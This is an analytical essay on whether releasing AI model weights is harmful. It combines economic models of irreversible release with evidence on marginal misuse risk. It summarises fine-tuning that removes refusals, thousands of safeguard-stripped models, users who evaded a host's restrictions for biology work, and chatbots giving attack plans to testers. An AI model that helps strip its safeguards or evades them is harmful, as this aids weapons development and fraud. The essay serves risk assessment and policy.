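Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, showed that quasi-option value is positive in such cases, but that waiting can still be the wrong choice. If the chance of harm in the example is 10 per cent, the quasi-option value is 0.18, yet releasing the model now is worth 1.33 and waiting only 0.81. Arrow and Fisher had already said that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and that people then weigh those benefits against the costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann also agreed with a critic that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and add it to an analysis afterwards, because it comes from an analysis that already includes what people expect to learn. So someone who objects to publishing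 a model's weights because doing so destroys option value still has to say what a developer would learn by waiting.

### When the truth comes with time

The example gives a precise answer to the question of when irreversibility matters. Let *p* be the probability that the model is harmful.

If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it now has no effect on the second period. The developer will know the truth by then, and can withdraw a harmful model or release a harmless one whatever it did before. Only the first period counts, so it should release the model if

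1 − 3*p* ≥ 0, or *p* ≤ 33 per cent.

If it cannot withdraw the model, it has to compare two periods of use, come what may, with one period of use that it can be sure is harmless:

1.9 × (1 − 3*p*) ≥ 0.9 × (1 − *p*), or *p* ≤ 1/4.8, about 21 per cent.

Losing the ability to withdraw the model therefore changes the decision only if the probability of harm is between 21 and 33 per cent. The developer should release the model below that range and hold it back above it, whether or not the release can be withdrawn.

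The range is much wider when the consequences last longer, because waiting still gives up only one period's benefit, while an irreversible mistake does harm in every later period. If the periods never end and each counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, their weights add up to 10. An irreversible release is then worth 10 × (1 − 3*p*), and waiting one period for the truth is worth 9 × (1 − *p*). The developer should make an irreversible release only if *p* is at most 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The threshold for a reversible release stays at 33 per cent.

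This result assumes that the developer learns the truth after one period. If that takes five periods, the limit for an irreversible release rises from 4.8 to 17 per cent, and if it takes ten, to 25 per cent. A developer that expects to learn nothing for a long time has little reason to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date, and the sectors using the technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become. Some sectors can then switch back to the old technology, but others cannot. Their example is secondary education, which may be unable to give up chatbots even if they prove bad for learning.

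Two further assumptions matter a great deal: society learns about the danger at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the first partly for simplicity, but they also think it is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used.

A sector should then adopt the technology when

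gain from a year's use > *p* × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it.

Here *p* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss covers all future years. In the numerical example, *p* starts at 0.2, λ is 0.05 and η is 0.5, so a year's gain has to exceed half a per cent of the lasting loss. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it offered any gain.

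It is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting in sectors where it could do little damage and extending to the others as *p* falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. The faster-growing technology takes longer because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. This result holds only where the damage would exceed what the sector produces with the technology. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

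The 40 and 60 years come from an illustrative example and are not forecasts. The example starts with the two technologies equally good, so a sector that switches at once gains nothing at first. With these settings, the adoption rule makes every sector wait about 18 years in the slower case and about 9 in the faster one. Some of that delay comes from the starting point and would happen even if the risk were smaller. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the values are hugely uncertain.

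Companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt the technology too early because they count only their own losses, as developers do in the dangerous valley. In the two-period example, a developer that bears only half the harm will make an irreversible release if the probability of harm is no more than 51 per cent, but the right limit is 21 per cent. A tax on use could stop companies from adopting too early if the government knew the damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also prove that some version of a simpler rule, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, is better than no regulation.

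They call a technology irreversible when sectors that would like to stop using it can't. After an open release of a model's weights, though, most honest users can stop whenever they like, and the harm comes from people who don't want to. The argument for waiting is still the same in both cases, because harm continues after people know about it.

### When only use brings out the truth

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people can discover the danger without using the technology in the world, which he calls "lab learning". The assumption suits medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in use, but he doubts that it suits AI whose results depend on how people respond. In schools, for example, a chatbot might demotivate pupils by making their work harder to assess,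 but over the years it might also give them new ways to learn. A short trial would detect the loss of motivation but could easily miss the new ways to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to judge before people use a system.

Gans's model has two periods. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who have the technology, rising from zero if nobody uses it to certainty if everybody does.

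With the numbers from the example, releasing a model that the developer can withdraw is now worth

(1 − 3*p*) + 0.9 × (1 − *p*) = 1.9 − 3.9*p*.

The first part is the average result of using the model before anyone knows the truth, and the second is the benefit of continuing if it proves harmless. The total is positive up to *p* = 49 per cent. In general the limit is (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* the harm and δ the discount factor. (Gans's draft of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator when it states this result, which would raise the limit to 90 per cent. The payoffs in the draft's own proof give a plus sign.)

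Between 33 and 49 per cent, the developer should release the model even though it expects to lose in the first period. At 40 per cent, for example, the expected loss is 0.2, but the information is worth more because it leads to a second period worth 0.54 on average.

A developer that can't withdraw the model learns the truth too late to act on it. Each period is worth 1 − 3*p* on average, so the highest tolerable probability of harm is 33 per cent. The table gives this limit for each case, including an endless series of periods, where the same reasoning applies.

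| How people learn the truth | Periods | Release can be withdrawn | Release can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Two | 33% | 21% |
| By waiting | Endless | 33% | 4.8% |
| Only by using the model | Two | 49% | 33% |
| Only by using the model | Endless | 83% | 33% |

Gans is right that learning from use can turn the case for caution into a case for speed, but most of the gain comes from releases that the developer can withdraw. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, he likewise says that reversibility strengthens the case for moving faster. The 83 per cent limit would be reckless for most real systems. It follows from assuming that one period of harm causes a loss of only 3 and that the developer then stops the harm completely.

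Gans also considers releasing a technology to only some users, which changes the result when the release can't be withdrawn. At a 33 per cent probability of harm, an irreversible release to everyone is worth nothing on average. A release to half the possible users is worth 0.15, because if the technology is harmful, there is an even chance of finding out while the other half are still unaffected. This chance to learn can make a partial release the best choice where a developer that couldn't learn would release to everyone or to no one. At a 25 per cent probability of harm, that developer would release to everyone, but the best choice under Gans's assumptions is to release to 78 per cent of users. At 35 per cent, it would release to no one, but the best choice is 46 per cent.

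Restricting a technology to some of its possible users works when it arrives as equipment, such as a machine that a factory can't easily remove. It works badly for weights, because a developer that gives a model to half its possible users can't keep it from the other half. A hosted service can restrict the number of customers. If the developer hosts the model first and publishes the weights only after it has proved harmless, its limit is 49 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for publishing at once.

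A developer that runs a hosted trial sees how people use the model under its safeguards, but this may be poor evidence of what they would do with a copy that has none. The developer might therefore learn too little from hosting to justify publishing the model later, and have no safe way to learn the rest.

Fisher and Hanemann had raised much the same issue long before, in the debate about land. Only drilling can show whether there is enough oil off the coast of California to be worth extracting. But biologists can study a plant's medicinal value without anyone clearing the forest it grows in, and Fisher and Hanemann thought this kind of learning was often more relevant. Where learning does require use, the answer also depends on how much use is needed. If a small pilot would show everything, there is no reason to go further until the results are in.

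Whether losing the ability to withdraw an AI release changes the decision probably depends on the harm. Specialists can test before release whether a model gives useful help with making a toxin. It is much harder to test in advance whether millions of people will come to trust its medical advice too much. The case for waiting is stronger when tests can answer the question before release, and the questions that matter most for catastrophic misuse are of this kind.

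In a newspaper commentary, Gans (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, and for ways to make AI adoption more reversible. On this point, his view is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's than their headline results suggest. In both models, it is better to limit use at first when a mistake would be permanent, at least over a range of probabilities, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption in a few sectors might be worthwhile if people learned from it. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post on an early version of their paper, made the same point and added that rival nations might go ahead regardless.

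### Adding accidents and misuse

The examples so far have one kind of harm. A release of dual-use research prevents some accidents and adds some misuse, and the two may last for different lengths of time. A simple formula allows for this:

net change in harm = −*A* × (years of protected use) + *M* × (years misuse continues).

*A* is the accident harm the release prevents each year, and *M* is the misuse harm it adds each year. A negative total means the release reduces harm overall. The formula treats *A* and *M* as constant and leaves out structural risk and every benefit other than safety.

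Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *A* is 4 and *M* is 1.

| What happens | Years of protected use | Years of misuse | Net change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host finds the misuse after six months and blocks it, but keeps the model running | 2 | 0.5 | −8 + 0.5 = −7.5 |
| The host can stop the misuse only by withdrawing the whole model after six months | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 |
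| The weights are public, and the protection ends long before the misuse | 2 | 10 | −8 + 10 = +2 |
| The weights are public, and the protection lasts as long as the misuse | 10 | 10 | −40 + 10 = −30 |

The irreversible release raises total harm in the third case, but in the fourth it reduces harm by far more than either of the hosted ones. Irreversibility alone doesn't turn a helpful release into a harmful one. The misuse has to outlast the protection, and by a definite factor. The release breaks even when

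years of misuse ÷ years of protected use = *A* ÷ *M*.

Here the ratio is 4, so two years of protection can make up for eight years of misuse. If *M* were larger than *A*, the release would do net harm even if both lasted equally long, and a host would have to stop the misuse before the protection ended to break even.

A release can stop preventing accidents while it can still be misused. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is easier to control than its rivals. Honest users benefit until a better model comes out, perhaps two years later, that would have been just as safe without the release. Once they switch, the old copies prevent no more accidents, but someone who wants a capable model without safeguards can still use them. The protection could instead outlast the risk of misuse if the developer publishes a method of making models easier to control. If later developers build on it,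 the method might prevent accidents for decades.

Misuse may also change over time. If better defences halve it every year, it adds 1 unit of harm in the first year, half a unit in the second, and never more than 2 in total, however long the copies survive. That is much less than two years of protection saves. If better tools make the old model more dangerous, so that misuse doubles every year, it adds 15 units in four years, nearly twice what the protection saves. Showing that copies last for ever is therefore not enough to prove that a release does net harm.

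A developer also has to compare the forms of release, since an open release might reduce harm and a hosted one might reduce it further. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that serious misuse appears. With two years of protected use, the average result is −5.5 for an open release with ten years of misuse and −7.9 for a hosted one whose developer blocks the misuse after six months. Both are better than no release, and hosting is better than open release by about 2.4 unless the open release prevents more accidents. It might do so by reaching people who couldn't use the hosted model, or because outsiders find faults that the host would have missed. The two would be equal if the open release prevented about 30 per cent more accidents. Nobody knows whether openness has an effect this large, but for a particular release that question is more useful than whether the release is reversible.

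### When harm comes before the warning

All these calculations assume that harm builds up gradually, so a developer who discovers it can still prevent most of it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that can switch back does so as soon as the disaster strikes and suffers no damage. In the accident and misuse formula, a host that acts after six months prevents nine and a half of the ten years of misuse.

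If a developer learns that its model is dangerous only after someone has used it to kill many people, withdrawing the model can at best prevent a second attack. Suppose the harm in the two-period example is 1,000 instead of 3. When people learn only from use, the highest tolerable probability of harm falls from 49 per cent to about 0.19 per cent for a release that the developer can withdraw, and from 33 per cent to 0.1 per cent for one it can't, so in both cases the developer has to be almost certain that the model is safe.

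A host that monitors use may still prevent such an attack by closing the account while the attacker is still preparing. The ability to recall a model after something has gone wrong matters most for harm that is serious, repeated and slow enough to interrupt, such as fraud or a long series of attacks on computer systems.

For the same reason, nobody should rely on a model's use to find out whether it can cause a catastrophe. Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he thinks are similar to those people feared from the internet. He doesn't propose testing for mass death by trial and error. He also leaves out the concentration of power, because it isn't clear that learning could guide policy on it. Acemoglu and Lensman treat a unit of damage as equal to a unit of lost output, and note that this may be wrong when human survival is at stake. Both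 papers are therefore more informative about ordinary harms than about the ones that make irreversible releases most worrying.

### What delay costs

The two-period example includes one drawback of waiting, which is that people miss the benefit in the meantime. If a safer model would prevent accidents from the day of its release, holding it back for a year lets a year's worth of them happen.

Delaying a release also produces no information by itself. Fisher and Hanemann point out that information usually arrives only because somebody spends money to get it. A developer that postpones a release but runs no tests gives up the benefits of an earlier release and still has to guess. Gans reports that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that private companies generally have less incentive to learn about harms than society would want. A government that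 orders a delay would therefore have to make sure someone researches those harms.

Delay can add to the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how much capability increases. Safety research reduces both. If nobody learns anything about safety and only the first danger exists, slower progress means more months of exposure at each level of capability. In the paper's main scenario, where safety research continues, slowing development so that a period of rapid progress lasts 69 months instead of 18 cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. These results are about the pace of development, not the release of finished models, but in both cases it matters whether people use the extra time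 to make the technology safer.

### The probabilities are mostly guesses

Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which the median AI expert put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 10 per cent, and doubled that figure to allow for lesser disasters. The 75 per cent in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is a judgement from another group's worked example, and the paper also uses 25 per cent as an alternative. None of these figures is a measurement or an estimate of the effect of a single release.

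The guesses matter because they fall in the range where the answer changes. If the truth emerges with time, a 20 per cent probability of harm just justifies an irreversible release in the two-period example but falls far short of justifying one in the endless version. If the truth emerges only through use, the release is justified in both. Two careful people could therefore agree on the probability of harm and still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how people learn.

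Some conclusions don't depend on the exact numbers. If the benefits and harm are the same, the limit for a release that can't be withdrawn is never higher than for one that can. Irreversibility also matters little when harm is very unlikely or very likely. Between those extremes, *M*, the misuse that a release adds, is probably the most useful quantity to estimate, because people have been publishing the weights of capable models for several years and some of the results are known.

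## How much danger have open releases added so far?

A swindler who uses a downloaded model to write a fraudulent email might otherwise have written it himself or asked a hosted chatbot to do it, so the model's release did not necessarily cause the fraud. The marginal risk of a release, *M* in the earlier formula, is only the harm it adds. The evidence on marginal risk comes from experiments and from cases of real misuse.

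### How to estimate marginal risk

Zhang credits the concept to Kapoor and colleagues, who published a framework for it in 2024. An assessor first names a specific threat, such as email fraud, then finds out what people could do before the release and how well existing defences cope, and finally estimates the added harm.

Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the framework, explains some of its results in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay he wrote with a colleague. They judged the marginal risk of open models at the time to be low for automatically finding software flaws but substantial for making sexual images of real people without their consent. For fraudulent emails, they point to defences that work no matter who or what wrote the message, such as scanners and lists of malicious websites. For biological weapons, they argue that the information is already on the internet and that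 the hard part is the practical work.

An estimate of the added harm has to include changes in both the success rate and the number of attempts, as well as the effect of defences. As an invented example, suppose scammers make 1,000 attempts a month, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim £500. The monthly loss is £10,000. A new model raises the success rate to 3 per cent and attracts newcomers, who make another 500 attempts a month. The loss rises to £22,500, so the release has added £12,500. If email filters stop four-fifths of all attempts both before and after the release, it adds only £2,500.

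Tests of a model's abilities provide some evidence about the success rate, little about the filters, and none about the newcomers, who account for more than half of the added loss in this example.

Estimates of the added danger also depend on what assessors compare the release with. A new open-weight model may add a great deal of danger compared with a search engine and almost none compared with an open-weight model released a month earlier. Zhang notes that assessors often struggle to agree on a baseline.

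### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Other developers had usually estimated the harm from an open release by measuring how often the model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what people can do with a copy they have altered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to measure what altered copies could do. They made versions of the larger model that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

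They compared the biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model meaningfully helps beginners create known biological threats.

The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The altered model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though some of the differences were too small to mean much. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. The cybersecurity tests compared it only with o3, and it did no better on any of them. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

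Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and judged that even the altered versions did not reach High in either field.

Later summaries can give a different impression from the original paper. Zhang writes that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3 on a test where, in the original paper, the altered version scored a point above o3. He may be describing another version. He also reports the paper's conclusion that the release could add new biological capabilities, but leaves out its judgement that the addition was small.

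The study has weaknesses that could make the danger look larger or smaller than it was. Wallace and colleagues altered their own model but not its open-weight rivals, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they used fairly simple tools and limited training material, so someone else might get more out of the model. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release, although it published enough detail for others to criticise its assessment.

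For the comparison with o3, Wallace and colleagues used a version without refusals to represent what a determined person might get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards. If those safeguards usually work, most wrongdoers can't get that much help from o3, so an open-weight model of similar ability adds more danger than the comparison suggests.

Small marginal risks can also add up. Suppose ten open-weight models come out one after another, each scoring 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer can truthfully say its own model adds little, yet together they have added 30 points. Since nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. Their study is decent evidence that one release added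 little in August 2025, but it doesn't measure how much all the open releases up to then had added together.

### A trial with beginners

A high score on a written test doesn't show that a model can help a person do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether models help people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants each worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading hosted models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

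The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few participants succeeded that AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

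Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the task of growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded and 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.)

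The trial shows that access to the best chatbots of mid-2025 wasn't enough to make ordinary beginners competent at this laboratory work. About 95 per cent of participants with chatbots failed, even with a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions. A real attacker would also have to set up the laboratory and obtain materials, which the trial left out.

It is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. We can also learn little from it about people with training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and it does not cover newer models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and other evidence suggests the question was less settled by 2026. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons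 of mass destruction.

All the models in the trial were hosted, so it provides only indirect evidence about open releases. If the best hosted models gave beginners little help in mid-2025, weaker open-weight models probably helped them no more. This inference applies to the models people could download then, and it becomes less useful with each stronger open release.

### Altered models and downloads

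According to a May 2026 Financial Times investigation, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, people had used one piece of software to make more than 3,500 altered models without their original safeguards, and others had downloaded these models 13 million times. Both figures come from the software's creator. The download count doesn't measure harm, because one person can download the same model many times and many people who want a model that never refuses don't plan to hurt anyone.

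Other counts are higher. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 such models. In late September 2026 the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised models without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The gap probably reflects different search terms and ways of counting copies. *Beyond the Binary* had earlier counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on the platform in total.

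These numbers show that altered models are easy to find, so a developer can't count on trained refusals to limit the harm from an open release. How many people use altered models for harm is still unmeasured, but Tech Against Terrorism's report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Its tests measured whether a model supplies what someone asks for, not whether that person could act on it.

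Sexual images made without consent are the best-documented harm from open releases. The misuse is easy to see because people have shared thousands of models of real individuals on public websites, and victims can come across the images. Existing defences are also weaker than they are against fraudulent email, because a filter can't undo the humiliation once other people have seen an image.

### Misuse that hosts detect

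Companies that host their own models have published much more about misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biology. The biology section describes five cases of researchers who used the chatbot Claude for advanced work that could help someone develop biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. These users had got round the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, according to McPhillips' CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic banned their accounts.

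In these cases, people with relevant expertise sought this kind of help and took steps to hide it, which is evidence of attempted misuse or something close to it. The cases don't show that any of these people meant to build a weapon, since the same research can have peaceful uses. They also don't show how much Claude added to what such people could have done without it, so we can't use them to estimate marginal risk.

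Narayanan and his colleague point out that a host can find such cases much more easily by reviewing an account's whole history than by judging one request at a time, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests together and compare them with later events. The developer of an open-weight model has no such history to review.

Even when a company hosts its own models, the number of accounts it bans doesn't directly measure dangerous behaviour. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the second half of 2025. These bans cover every kind of policy violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and the number also depends on how many people sign up and how hard the company looks for violations.

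Hosts also miss some misuse, or act too late. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism listed 30 plots or attacks in which people had used AI, with more than 70 deaths in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The article gives the example of a car bomb in Delhi that killed at least a dozen people in November 2025. One of the plotters had used YouTube and ChatGPT, a hosted model, for research. The deaths don't measure how much AI added, because the attackers might have learned the same things elsewhere.

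Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, from December 2026, draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They said the group had used the major AI systems since 2023 to make its weapons deadlier, plan tactics and keep its operations secret. It also reports that US Government Accountability Office investigators tested four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and got workable attack plans from all of them.

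### Why the two records can't be compared directly

Almost every named case of terrorist or biological misuse involves a hosted model, but this does not show that private copies are safer.

In an invented example, people misuse hosted models 100 times and private copies 100 times. Hosts detect 30 of the cases on their models, while police and journalists uncover 5 of those on private copies. The published record then contains six times as many cases for hosted models, although the true numbers are equal. Nobody can correct for this difference, because nobody knows what share of misuse goes undetected in each group. Narayanan and his colleague complained in their 2024 essay that developers published too little to show how well even their own monitoring worked.

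But detection may explain only part of the difference. Open releases may really have added less misuse so far, because far more people use the popular chatbots than run a model themselves, and a wrongdoer may well prefer whatever is easiest and most capable. The Boko Haram interviews fit this explanation, because they didn't depend on a host's monitoring and the former members still described using the major systems. That is only one group, though, and other groups may have learned to avoid companies that keep records.

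Publicity can also distort the record. When a company that hosts a model announces that it has stopped a dangerous customer, it also advertises its safeguards, and Anthropic has publicly argued against the claim that open weights make AI safer. This is a reason to want outsiders to check the cases Anthropic reports, though it doesn't make them false.

The bias should be smaller for the worst harms. If someone killed hundreds of people with the help of a private copy, investigators would seize the attacker's computers and probably find the model. Although a lack of reports means almost nothing for petty fraud with private copies, it is real evidence that no mass killings with them have happened.

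### The Belfer Center's forecasts

Each side could make the disagreement more precise by stating in advance what it expects. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Casper and his co-authors imagine that such an event has happened and ask which mistakes led to it. They make nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. They count an event as "major" if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, a threshold they took from some of the laws on advanced AI.

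Casper told Harvard Gazette what he expects. The table sets out how anyone could test it.

| What Casper expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The first major event will probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one | A major attack with the help of a well-safeguarded hosted model |
| An open-weight model may match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 | No open-weight model with comparable results by then |
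| There is a credible risk of a major event within months or a year or two, if not already | Little, since a risk can be credible without leading to an event |
| Something of the kind will happen eventually | Nothing, because there is no deadline |

The first forecast is the most relevant to decisions about release, but it has a loophole. After an attack, people could call any hosted model's safeguards poor because they had failed. A fair test would require someone to grade the main hosted models' safeguards beforehand. Casper says the best combination of safeguards, including monitoring of users over time, is quite strong, so the forecast would be wrong if an attacker got past that combination.

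The prediction also groups open-weight models with careless hosts. If it came true because of a careless host, that would support better monitoring but would not be evidence against open releases. Even an attack with a downloaded model would not show that the attackers needed it.

The second forecast is easier to check, and it affects the older estimates. Narayanan and his colleague could reasonably call the marginal risk of finding software flaws low in 2024. Casper thinks recent hosted models are far better than people at persistent attacks on computer systems, and if an open-weight model reaches that level, someone will have to reassess that risk. Passing a capability test would still not establish harm, since harm also depends on defences.

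Other specialists expect less dramatic effects. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the feared threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. Both views fit the record so far. The historical argument is less reassuring about open-weight models, because a free model that never refuses and runs offline could become the kind of cheap, adaptable tool that terrorists have preferred.

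### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Open releases have clearly made it easier to produce sexual images of real people. They have probably added to fraud and other abuse too, but nobody can say how much, because wrongdoers already had alternatives. In December 2026, Homeland Security News Wire reported that the known cases of terrorists using AI had still not reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that safety experts warn about.

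If open releases were causing one catastrophic attack a year on average, the chance of having seen none in the past three years would be about 5 per cent. So anyone who expected in 2023 that downloadable models would lead to frequent catastrophes has been wrong so far.

The record so far is weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose 20 groups a decade attempt an attack that would kill ten million people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Suppose also that open-weight models make success 1.4 times as likely, which is the size of the uncertain benefit in the laboratory trial. The trial tested beginners on single tasks, so this figure is only an illustration. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.028 a decade, which adds an average of 80,000 deaths a decade.

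The chance of a decade with no successful attack is about 98 per cent without the models and 97 per cent with them. Because these chances are so close, ten years without a successful attack would hardly help anyone decide whether the models were adding thousands of deaths a year on average or none. These numbers are invented and could be far too high, but the same difficulty arises with any catastrophe that is rare enough.

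Developers also can't infer the marginal risk of publishing a stronger model from this evidence. The worst-case study and the laboratory trial both used models from 2025, and the years without a catastrophe mostly reflect models weaker than those people can download now. A developer has to test the new model in its altered form, compare it with what wrongdoers can actually obtain, and then judge how far the result applies outside the laboratory.

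## Does holding back help if others release and defenders need the same models?

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can't make its rivals do the same. If one of them publishes an equally capable model a few months later, wrongdoers get the capability anyway, and the careful developer has given up the benefits of openness for a short delay. The strength of this replaceability objection depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use it.

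### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines the results of many tests. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the average was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

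*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only skill at attacking computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the long ones. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

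Newer figures don't show the gap closing further. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber skills. British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks, according to The Decoder.

All these figures give the age of the closed models that open models now match. Other developers may take more or less time to match today's closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

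Judging by the recent record, a leading developer that keeps its weights private delays wide access by roughly four to seven months. In the earlier invented example, an open release added one unit of misuse a year for ten years. If a rival publishes an equivalent model after six months, holding back prevents half a unit of misuse instead of ten.

The objection that others will release anyway is strongest for a developer whose model is no better than those people can already download. It is weaker for a leading developer, because publishing its weights would immediately end the delay before others can download a comparable model, and would give every rival a better model to build on. Expecting others to release can also cause the releases. If ten developers each publish because they expect one of the others to, wrongdoers get the capability sooner than if all ten had waited.

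### What a few months can buy

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that nobody can keep a capability from wrongdoers forever. Training the most capable model keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. A terrorist needs a fixed level of ability, not the newest model, so trying to deny it permanently would become more invasive and less effective every year.

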